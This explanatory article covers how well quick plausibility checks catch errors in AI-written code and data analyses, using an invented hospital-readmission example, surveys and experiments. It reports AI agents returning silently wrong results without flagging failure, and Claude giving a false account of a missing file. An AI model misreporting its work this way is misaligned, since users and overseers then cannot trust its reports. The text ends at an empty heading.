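# How well cheap plausibility checks catch errors in AI-generated technical work

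## The errors in AI-generated technical work and how people check for them

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of the code that scientists, analysts and engineers use. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the model returns a program, often with the numbers and plots it produces. An agent, which is a model with permission to run software, also runs its own code, responds to error messages and tries again before returning a result. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the result, often in only a few minutes.

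In those minutes, people mostly do a plausibility check, a quick test of whether a result looks right, without redoing the work. They run the program to see whether it finishes, look at a plot, compare a number with a rough expectation, skim the code, or try a few cases with obvious answers. The usefulness of such a check depends on its catch rate (the share of the errors present that it finds) and on how common errors were before the check. These two quantities and a few others determine the remaining risk, the probability that work which has passed a check still contains an error.

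Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A loud error causes a crash or produces an impossible value, such as a negative age. A silent error leaves the program running and the output believable. An omission is an error in which something is missing, such as a step, a variable or a disclosure. Most omissions are silent because there is no wrong line to look at.

Silent errors can be crude. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without a rule for pairing their rows, so the software combined every row of one with every row of the other, producing a tidy table in which 20 of the 25 rows were meaningless. In another task, the agent lost a whole year of data while joining tables, again without any warning. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from ordinary data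 work, such as a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. An agent may also say that it left out trial accounts when its query included them.

### Why there is often no right answer to compare with

The obvious way to check a program is to compare its output with an independently known correct answer, which software engineers call an oracle. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out a few salaries by hand, but scientific code often has no oracle. In their review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), Upulee Kanewala and James Bieman found that 30% of the studies they covered reported this problem. An oracle may be missing because the program was written to find an answer that nobody has yet, or because the calculation is too complex for anyone to easily say what the correct output should be.

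Researchers use substitutes such as a second program for the same job, measurements, simplified data, and special cases with exact mathematical solutions. Kanewala and Bieman also list professional judgement, which in practice means that an expert looks at the number and decides whether it seems right. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) describes a more disciplined version. Someone who computes a property of a material cannot know the value in advance, but can compare it with the values for well-known materials of the same class. If it is statistically similar to them, it is likely to be correct, although a wrong value within the usual range would also pass this check.

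Much the same is true of data analysis, where the script is needed only because the analyst doesn't already know the mean or the size of the effect.

### The readmission example

The readmission example is invented, with five deliberate faults, because nobody can be sure of having found every error in a real case. An analyst asks an AI for a script that analyses 10,000 hospital admissions and reports the mean cost of an admission and the effect of a follow-up phone call on readmission within 30 days. The script runs and prints both results. In this example, the true mean cost is $12,000 and 15% of patients are readmitted within 30 days. Each fault is easiest to consider as if it were the only one.

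In the unit fault, the billing file stores costs in cents but the script treats them as dollars. Every cost comes out 100 times too high, which gives a mean of $1.2 million, and the software gives no warning. Whether this counts as loud depends on the reader. Anyone who knows roughly what a hospital stay costs will question the figure, but someone who doesn't may copy it into a report.

The join fault arises when the script adds a second table by matching rows on a patient identifier. The identifier is not unique in the second table, so 800 admissions each match two rows and are counted twice. These admissions cost 1.5 times the average, so the computed mean is (10,000 + 800 × 1.5) / 10,800 = 1.037 times the true mean, an error of about 4%. The script prints $12,444, which would not look wrong to anyone expecting about $12,000. The row count would reveal the fault, because it is 10,800 instead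 of 10,000, but the script does not print it.

The default fault comes from a library function, ready-made code that the script uses to estimate the effect of the call. Unless the programmer chooses otherwise, the function drops every row with a missing field. Here it drops 1,200 rows without warning and bases the estimate on the other 8,800. If the fields are missing at random, the estimate loses some precision. If they are missing mostly for, say, emergency patients whose forms nobody completed, the estimate describes a different group of patients from the one the analyst meant to study.

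With the boundary fault, the script counts a readmission only when fewer than 30 days have passed, although the definition includes day 30, so it records patients who return on that day as not readmitted. If readmissions fell evenly over days 1 to 30, the script would miss one in thirty and report a rate of 14.5%.

The omission fault is that the script does not adjust for how ill the patients were. Suppose half the patients are seriously ill, and 20% of them are readmitted within 30 days, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the phone call has no effect, but that nurses reach 70% of the less ill patients and only 30% of the seriously ill ones. Then 13% of the patients who got a call are readmitted, compared with 17% of those who did not. The script's results would make the call appear to prevent readmissions, even though every line of the script works as intended.

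The example is invented, but studies of AI agents report similar faults. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a set of long data-analysis tasks, classes joins on the wrong key and filters with the wrong boundary as errors of "correct intent, wrong code". The unit fault fits a category in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where agents reusing neuroscience data made assumptions about what the data meant without checking them against the raw data or the documentation.

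### What kinds of error turn up, and how often

The measured error rate of AI-written code depends on the model, the task and how thoroughly people check the code.

Errors that cause a visible failure are the easiest to collect. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) analysed 86,726 pieces of code, written by seven AI models in four programming languages, that would not compile (translate into a form the computer can run) or that failed while running. Even the largest models often made simple mistakes. The code also tended to lack basic checks on its input, which does no harm until an odd input arrives. Because every sample had already visibly failed, the study cannot show how often AI-written code runs without failing but gives a wrong answer.

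*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), in its current version, reviews 126 studies that appeared up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the program computes the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the studies. Stability bugs, a mixed group that covers reliability, speed and ease of maintenance, appear in 59%, and syntax errors, which stop the program from running, appear in 48%. These percentages don't show how often a user will encounter each kind of bug, because a study that found one syntax error and a thousand functional bugs counts once in each category.

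Gao and colleagues compared successive GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, and found that low-level bugs became rarer as the models improved, while logical bugs stood out more. They caution that researchers have studied some of these models far more than others, and so have found more kinds of bug in them. They also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered syntax errors the easiest to fix and found misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose.

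Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a single 21,000-line tool that Claude wrote entirely, including the tests, over several weeks. Most earlier research looks only at commits, the versions of the code saved to the project's history, so it misses what the AI broke and repaired between them. Leith searched the session transcripts for sequences in which a test failed, Claude edited something, and the test then passed. Some of these were not real errors, because Claude sometimes broke code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. An AI sorted the sequences, and a human checked every one it classed as an error.

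Of 105 code-writing events, 15 introduced a real error (14.3%). Eight of the errors were in the tests, and three more were tests that Claude had not updated after a correct change. The other four, or 3.8% of all events, were in the program itself. Claude corrected all 15 before committing the code.

That result is encouraging but has a large gap, because Leith could count only the errors that Claude's own tests exposed. If Claude wrote the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test, the test would pass and the error would not appear among the 15. Claude's replies to the user were also less reliable than the final code might suggest, since roughly one in four or five contained a factual error. In one, Claude blamed a missing file on a barrier between its own workspace and the user's, when the file had never existed.

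Models have improved a lot since most of the studies in Gao and colleagues' review. Leith notes that in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Newer models still fail fairly often at harder scientific work. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), published in August, Claude Opus 5 failed 62 times over 119 scientific programming tasks. Only four of these were runtime or evaluation failures, while 24 came from wrong scientific knowledge or abstraction and 21 from repairs that were incomplete or did not fit the rest of the system. GPT-5.6 had 71 scientific failures on the same tasks. Totals like these go out of date within months, so the mix of failures is probably the more lasting finding.

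Other recent studies found a similar pattern. In a manual review of 200 failures, *CODA-BENCH* (2026) found that crashes, timeouts and similar problems accounted for 6.5% of GPT-5.5's failures and 12.6% of those of the weaker Kimi-K2.6. Faulty analysis logic accounted for 44% of GPT-5.5's failures, and failure to find the relevant data for another 33%. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that better models make fewer mistakes about scope and about which variables to use, but still choose unsuitable methods and misjudge relationships between variables, which are errors of the same kind as the omission fault.

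Yan and colleagues measured how often a data-analysis agent gives wrong results without reporting a failure. They audited DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with known answers). It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (69.8%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. About 42% of the substantive answers it delivered were silently wrong. That figure is not a reliable estimate for everyday work, because the tasks are hard and the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models.

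When Yan and colleagues used a system they had built to check each operation automatically, errors in transforming the data, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection, where the agent analyses the wrong slice of the data, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A rule can reject a merge with no pairing condition, but it is much harder to write one that detects when the agent has selected different patients from the ones the analyst meant.

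An earlier good result is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, more than 20% of subtasks received a different grade when the same agent repeated them, and about 5% changed from a match to an incorrect answer or the reverse.

### What researchers say they do

The best source on everyday habits of using and checking AI is O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty's survey of researchers who write code, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). They collected 1,272 responses in July and August 2025 and kept 868 after removing incomplete and ineligible ones. Respondents who used AI in their research programming described one recent task: their goal, how they used the tool, and how they decided that its output was acceptable. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task alone, in the tool, and in their own evaluation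 of the output.

This produced 527 written accounts, of which 506 were clear enough to classify. Nearly all came from the United States and 94% from higher education. Student research assistants were the largest group, and the median respondent had six years of programming experience. All three authors independently classified two batches of 25 accounts to settle the categories, and O'Brien then classified most of the rest. They counted a check only if the respondent explicitly mentioned it. They counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account referred to a test suite, a stored set of tests that programmers can rerun after every change.

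| Check | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulting a reference, such as documentation | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
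| A test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checking the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI | 2 | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some accounts mention several checks, though 49% mention just one. The checks varied with the task. Of the 88 people who described debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code, and many of them were just seeing whether the error message had gone. Of the 100 who described making a plot, 56 looked at the plot, and one wrote, "I probably accept it immediately." O'Brien and colleagues aren't worried about this when the change was cosmetic, which is reasonable, since looking at a plot is enough to check whether its bars were recoloured. Looking is a much weaker check if the script also joined or filtered the data before plotting it. A few respondents checked more carefully. One made two small mock data files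 with easily determined answers and ran them through the code.

O'Brien and colleagues think that whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI matters more than the usual distinction between formal and informal checks. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same AI to explain itself all rely on evidence from within that exchange. Hand calculations, known results and colleagues, which are in the lower half of the table, provide evidence that comes at least partly from outside it.

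Respondents were fairly confident in their own evaluations, with average ratings around 4 out of 5, but their confidence had no reliable connection with the checks they reported. People who mentioned several checks were no more confident than people who mentioned one (a correlation of 0.05). Confidence correlated more strongly with trust in the tool (0.33) and with belief in one's own ability to do the task alone (0.30). Programming experience had little bearing on which checks people mentioned, but respondents with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while more experienced respondents tended to trust themselves more.

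This result has two possible explanations, and O'Brien and colleagues do not choose between them. One is that short written answers are an imprecise measure of checking. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the output with what they expected, so the study could have missed a real link between checking and confidence. The other is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking, which would fit with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for its errors.

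In an earlier study, *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists and examined logs of their work with AI. Running the code and looking at the output was again the most common check, and the scientists were mostly confident that they would catch errors. The logs contained several cases where the AI had introduced behaviour that the scientist did not intend and that could have affected the science. These cases show that such confidence can be misplaced, but 14 people are too few to show how often it is.

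The survey has other limits. Respondents described a single episode from memory. Some will have left out checks they made, and others may have exaggerated their diligence, since the questions invited them to describe their own care. The respondents were volunteers, probably more interested in programming than most scientists. Their accounts date from the summer of 2025, when 62% of them named ChatGPT as their main tool and most did not yet use agents that run and test their own code. O'Brien and colleagues expect checking to look quite different with agents, as people move from devising checks to judging the agent's checks.

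Observing people avoids some of the problems with self-report. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts examine the output of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool from 2023. In 41 of 52 checks (each one analyst on one task), the analyst began by reading the AI's explanation or code to find out what it had done. After noticing something odd, analysts often switched to checking whether the data made sense. One analyst suspected that a ranking of Nivea products had left out the separate brand Nivea Men, and filtered the original table for it. This switch makes sense because things the AI overlooked may be visible only in the data.

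Gu and colleagues had told the analysts that the output might be wrong and had shown them an error in a practice task. Even so, at least five faulty analyses raised no suspicion, since 39 of the 52 checks involved a faulty analysis and the analysts noticed a possible problem in only 34. In one task, the question was how many different products customers had returned, but the AI counted the units returned. An analyst looked through the original data, worked out the expected answer from the AI's own explanation and code, found that the result matched, and approved it.

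## How to calculate what a check misses

The analyst who approved the count of returned units did check it, and it passed. How much a pass like that should reassure us depends on the check's catch rate, d, and on two other quantities. The prior error probability, p, is the probability, before any check, that the work is wrong. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that the check flags correct work.

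### The risk after a pass

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 scripts and a fifth of them are wrong, so p = 0.2. Each script goes through a check with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Of the 200 wrong scripts, the check flags 120 and passes 80. Of the 800 correct ones, it flags 80 and passes 720. That makes 800 passes, of which 80, or 10%, are wrong. In general, wrong scripts that pass make up a share p(1 − d) of all scripts, and correct scripts that pass make up a share (1 − p)(1 − f), so

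remaining risk = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The check removed 60% of the wrong scripts but only halved the risk, because it also removed some correct ones.

The result depends heavily on p, which people seldom know for their own work. If only 2% of the scripts were wrong initially, the same check would leave a risk of 0.9%. If 42% were wrong, which was the share of silently wrong answers in Yan and colleagues' audit, it would leave a risk of 24%.

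A check also has to flag wrong work more often than correct work. When d equals f, the formula returns p, however many scripts the check rejects. For example, d equals f when an analyst sends back untidy plots and wrong plots are no untidier than correct ones.

### Adding a second check

Repeated checks are easier to follow in odds, the ratio of wrong scripts to correct ones. Each pass multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which here is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The odds start at 0.25 (200 wrong to 800 correct) and fall to 0.11 after one pass. Passing a second, independent check of the same kind lowers them to 0.049, which means about 5% of the remaining scripts are wrong. Four such checks would lower that share to just under 1%, but together they would also flag 34% of the correct scripts.

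These figures hold only if the checks miss errors independently. If the second check misses the same errors as the first and raises the same false alarms, the risk stays at 10%. If it misses the same errors but raises new false alarms, the risk among scripts that pass both checks rises to 11%, because the second check removes only correct scripts.

Real failures can be far from independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports on two agents running on the same model, which failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. These agents were doing the work, not checking it, but a check that has the same model redo an analysis and compares the answers relies on the two runs failing independently. AI reviewers' errors can overlap too, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates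 that a panel of nine is equivalent to about two independent reviewers.

Using different people or programs helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) restates an argument by Eckhardt and Lee that even programs developed separately will tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared many versions of one program and found 429 cases in which two or more versions failed together. About 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

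### Why an average catch rate misleads

The same argument applies to checks, because some errors are much harder to see than others. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, cites research in which people caught close to 90% of misspellings that were not real words, about 70% of those that were, and about half of the logical errors in mathematics. They caught far fewer omissions.

Suppose half the errors in some work are easy and half are hard, and a check catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Two passes leave 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the easy errors and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Using the average catch rate of 50% gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The 16-percentage-point difference is the variance of the miss rate across errors (0.4²), so the more the errors differ in difficulty, the more the average understates how many remain.

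Each additional pass helps less. The first pass finds half of the errors, but the second finds only 18% of those that remain, because most of them are hard to find. After five passes, 30% of the errors are still there, whereas only 3% would be left if every pass found half of the remaining errors.

Adding a second check of a different kind can do much better. If the second check catches 10% of the errors that are easy for the first and 90% of the hard ones, its average is also 50%, but together the two miss only 9% of errors. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) likewise conclude in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of a combination depends on how the techniques' misses are related, as well as on how good each technique is.

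In the readmission example, checking the mean cost can reveal the unit fault but not the join fault, and a row count does the reverse. Neither would reveal the omission fault. It makes sense to run both checks, but there is little sense in repeating either.

### When the work contains many errors

So far each script has been simply right or wrong, but a large piece of work can contain many separate errors. Take a spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas, 1% of them wrong, which is within the range that Panko gives for audited spreadsheets. It has ten errors. A reader who catches 63% of them, somewhat better than Panko's figure of about half for people working alone, leaves 3.7 on average. The chance of catching all ten is 0.63 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1%, so the chance that at least one error remains is 99%. (If the number of errors varies randomly around ten, it is 97.5%.)

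Even a much better reader, who catches 90% of the errors, would leave at least one in 65% of such sheets. To have a 90% chance of producing an error-free sheet, the reader would have to catch about 99% of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may hardly affect the result, but you can't tell which ones from the catch rate alone.

### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

A short list of errors may mean that the work is clean or that the reviewer was careless. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists indicates how many errors each of them missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark, and release some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch are already marked.

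Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second one's 10, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about 80% of errors. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are 15 in all. The two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about one remains unfound.

George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If there are N errors and the two reviewers independently catch fractions d₁ and d₂ of them, they find about d₁N and d₂N errors, with about d₁d₂N in common. Multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of errors they both found gives an estimate of N.

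Klazar also proved a limit on how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value, but the limit is very conservative. With the catch rates in this example, it guarantees nothing for 15 errors, and there must be about 10,000 errors before it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true value 95% of the time.

For small numbers, statisticians often use a version called Chapman's estimate, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. The estimate here is 13 × 11 / 9 − 1 = 14.9. The usual variance formula, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies to a count of betting markets, gives a standard error of 1.2. Even if every assumption holds, the two lists are therefore compatible with zero to three unseen errors.

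The assumption most likely to fail is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 20 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 10 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and 8.2 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2 = 12.2, which is 39% too low. Together the reviewers have found 11.8 errors, so the estimate implies that about 0.4 remain, when 8.2 do. The easy errors create a large overlap, which makes both reviewers look thorough. An error that neither reviewer could find has no effect on the estimate, and the omission fault might be one for two people who only read the existing lines.

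Other problems push the estimate up. If the reviewers describe one of the eight shared errors so differently that nobody notices the match, the overlap falls to seven and the estimate rises to 17. False alarms also raise it. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that if one list is complete and correct and only 80% of the entries in the other are genuine, the estimate will be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the true number.

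*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested these methods on documents with a known number of defects. An earlier application to software inspections had no known total, so it relied on the inspectors' opinions of whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues used two experiments at NASA, in which 12 and 13 professionals separately read documents describing what a program should do. The documents contained 15 to 29 known defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared the estimates with the true number.

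With two readers, the median estimate from the type of method described above was 45% too low. The medians for two other methods were 36% and 52% too low, and another method had a more accurate median but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. Briand and colleagues considered an error of more than 20% too large for practical use, and no method was reliable enough with fewer than four readers. Multiplying the estimates by a correction factor did not solve this, because the corrected estimates were still well below the true number for some documents and were now well above it for others.

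For four or more experienced readers, they recommended a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations favoured the same method, but that people had too little experience applying it. The bias can also be upward. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that had arisen naturally in documents for a university course project, and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

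With two reviewers, the method is most useful as a warning. If the lists of 12 and 10 errors had only two in common, the estimated total would be 60, and the work would clearly need another look. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the work is clean.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

All of this arithmetic needs a value for d. Researchers usually measure it by planting known errors in some material, giving it to reviewers, and counting how many they find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 such errors in research manuscripts. One error changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left it at 2.25 in the results. Another changed the claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it surpassed all of them.

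Planting errors can also help estimate how many errors were already there, as Mills proposed for software in 1972. If a tester finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%. If the tester also finds 9 natural errors, there were probably about 12 in total, so about 3 remain. This works only if planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that planted errors are much easier to find, in which case the catch rate for natural errors is lower and more of them remain. The NASA experiments partly avoided this problem by putting back defects that people had really made, though someone had already found those defects.

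Researchers also partly choose how hard planted errors are to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71. That number is useful for comparing systems on the same errors, but it is not a catch rate for psychology papers in general, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in them. For example, a check that catches 90% of slips and 10% of omissions will score 74% on a test with four slips for every omission, but 26% on a test with four omissions for every slip.

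People in these experiments usually know there are errors to find, and often have no other task. Someone checking a script before a meeting may expect it to be right. If a check catches 60% of errors in an experiment but only 40% in ordinary work, the remaining risk in the first example is 14% instead of 10%. It is therefore safer to treat a catch rate from an experiment as an upper limit, unless the participants were doing their normal work and did not expect a test.

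Many experiments also don't measure false alarms. A reviewer who objects to every line would catch every planted error and get a perfect score if only catches were counted. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false alarms. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, with 512 from the best system and 125 from the worst. Some of the extra comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but experts would have to check each one to find out.

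If f in the first example were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the remaining risk after a pass would rise from 10% to 17%. The share of flagged scripts that were wrong would fall from 60% to 23%, so the person using the check would spend most of their follow-up time on correct work.

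## Rough estimates and arithmetic checks on reported numbers

The quickest way to check a printed number is to compare it with what you expected. Some researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey did a loose version of this when they relied on intuition. A more careful version is to estimate the answer and write the estimate down before looking at the result, because an estimate made afterwards is easily biased towards the result.

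### Estimating before looking

In the readmission example, the analyst could estimate the mean cost from a known total. If the hospital spends about $150 million a year on inpatients and admits about 10,000 of them, the estimate is $15,000 per admission, which is 25% above the true mean of $12,000 but close enough to be useful. Writing down the units also helps, because it prompts the analyst to ask whether the billing file is in dollars or cents.

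Some results are impossible regardless of the estimate. The mean cost must lie between the cheapest admission and the most expensive one, and the admissions together can't cost more than the hospital spends. If 17% of patients who didn't get the phone call are readmitted, even a call that prevented every readmission could lower the rate by only 17 percentage points, so a reported reduction of 25 points must be wrong. In physical simulations, conservation laws can provide exact values to check results against.

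The unit fault gives a mean of $1.2 million, which is 80 times the analyst's estimate and implies that the admissions cost $12 billion, far more than the hospital spends. The join fault gives a mean of $12,444, which is closer to the estimate of $15,000 than the correct figure is. The omission fault produces an apparent reduction of four percentage points, well within the bound.

### How large an error has to be

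A simple model shows which errors a rough estimate can catch. Suppose about two-thirds of an analyst's estimates fall between half and twice the true value. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, half and twice the true value are each 0.3 away from it, so the model gives the estimate a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale. The analyst becomes suspicious when the printed number and the estimate differ by more than a factor of 4, which is 0.6 on this scale, or two standard deviations.

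The check will then flag 4.5% of correct numbers because some estimates are bad. A number that is three times too high is 0.477 above the truth on the log10 scale, so the check flags it whenever the estimate is at least 0.125 too low. That is 0.42 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time. The table gives the share of printed numbers flagged for other errors, a stricter alarm, and a better estimate.

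| Printed number divided by true value | Estimate good to a factor of 2, alarm at 4 | Same estimate, alarm at 2 | Estimate good to a factor of 1.26, alarm at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 4.5% | 32% | 4% |
| 1.037 (join fault) | 4.5% | 32% | 4% |
| 1.15 | 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 2.2 | 19% | 57% | 92% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% | over 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | over 99% |
| 100 (unit fault) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

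The check catches the unit fault almost every time, but it flags the join fault no more often than it flags correct work. It is barely better at catching an error of 15%. Passing the check is weak evidence even against errors of a factor of 3. If a fifth of all scripts had such an error, about 15% of the scripts that passed would still have one.

Improving the estimate helps more than lowering the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 catches 73% of the factor-of-3 errors, but it also flags 32% of correct numbers. An estimate accurate to a factor of 1.26 catches nearly all of those errors with few false alarms. The estimate would have to be accurate to about 2% to catch the join fault even half the time at about the same false alarm rate, and an analyst who already knew the mean that accurately, perhaps from audited accounts, would have little need for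 the script to calculate it.

People sometimes have a precise enough expectation to catch a small error. In one conversation in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student correctly replied, "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT's answer was only about 10% too low, so a rough estimate would probably have missed the error.

### Experiments with a rigged calculator

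The model assumes that people always make an estimate and act on it. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested what people do when nobody asks them to check. They gave students an on-screen calculator that displayed wrong answers to certain problems, and told the students they were trying out a tutoring program.

The first experiment had 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. For half of them, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious of an answer if they retyped the calculation or entered the correct answer despite the display.

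Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21%) showed suspicion, compared with 8 of the 109 (7%) who used it for the division. Few of these students can have simply been in the habit of retyping calculations, because fewer than 2% of students with a working calculator retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division. When the program asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator said they had been suspicious of it.

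LaCour and colleagues then looked for an error that more people would notice. In small pilot studies, adding 30%, 60% or 90% made little difference, so the second experiment, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, added 120%. The calculator now gave 114 for the subtraction, which for half the students was meant to be their grandmother's age. On this problem, 53 of 87 users (61%) showed suspicion. Only 16 of 110 (15%) did on the division, where the calculator showed more than twice the right answer.

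The division results are close to the model's predictions for a rough estimator, which are 5% for the smaller error and 19% for the larger one. This may be a coincidence, since LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. They think most people who notice a wrong answer do so because something about it catches their attention. An age of 114 is much more likely to do that than a quotient of 1,240.

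The second experiment also included answers that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. Of 72 users, 42 (58%) showed suspicion when the calculator gave −9 × −7 as −63. Only 26 of 99 (26%) did when it gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of a number less than 1 can't be more than 1. Overall, students were no better at noticing broken rules than at noticing answers of the wrong size, and the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the type of error.

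Students who were better at mathematics showed suspicion more often in all three experiments. In the second, each additional correct answer on a 28-question test raised the odds of suspicion by about 13%. But these students were just as likely as the others to use the calculator. Concrete wording, such as asking for a grandmother's age instead of a difference between two numbers, had no clear effect when the error was 15% but a large effect when it was 120%. Such wording probably helps only when the wrong answer conflicts with something the reader knows. This gives analysts a reason to convert an abstract result into a familiar quantity, such as dollars per patient, before judging it.

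In the third experiment, 122 students could win a $5 gift card for doing well. They scored higher on the mathematics test than the earlier students, but LaCour and colleagues concluded that the prize did not make them more suspicious, although the results were mixed. The share of users who were suspicious fell slightly on the subtraction, to 53 of 96 (55%), but doubled on the division, to 28 of 94 (30%). A statistical model that combined the two problems showed no reliable difference from the second experiment. Since these were also different students, tested separately, the comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect of incentives.

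Researchers have used rigged calculators for decades. LaCour and colleagues cite a 1984 project by Reys and others on teaching estimation and a 1998 study of college students by Glasgow and Reys, which used them to test how far highly numerate people defer to a calculator. That deference is reasonable because calculators almost never make mistakes, but one might expect people to be more careful with a chatbot.

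### Wrong numbers from an AI

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and they could consult GPT-4o within the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or that intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation.

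In the first study, people who consulted the assistant rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. If we treat these as a catch rate and a false alarm rate, a person's acceptance of an answer was very weak evidence that it was right. If half the answers were wrong to begin with, about 46% of the accepted ones would still be wrong. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

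Incentives had a clearer effect here than in the calculator experiments. When participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a control group. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, because it showed people that the assistant made mistakes, but the study did not test the two separately. The puzzles are also an especially hard test, because the wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, so a quick intuitive check would often have confirmed them.

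People catch more errors when they know there are errors to find, though not always many more. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students looked for three errors in a calculation by ChatGPT o1. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, so on average they caught 56% of the errors. Forming an expectation before reading the AI's answer does not help if the expectation contains the same mistake. One student solved the problem first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and did not know what to do next.

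Stevens News reports an experiment in which learners could press a button to flag any problem in a chatbot's answers. They had an online textbook, access to search engines and the prospect of a small bonus, but their chance of successfully reporting an error was only about 15%.

### Checking whether the numbers agree

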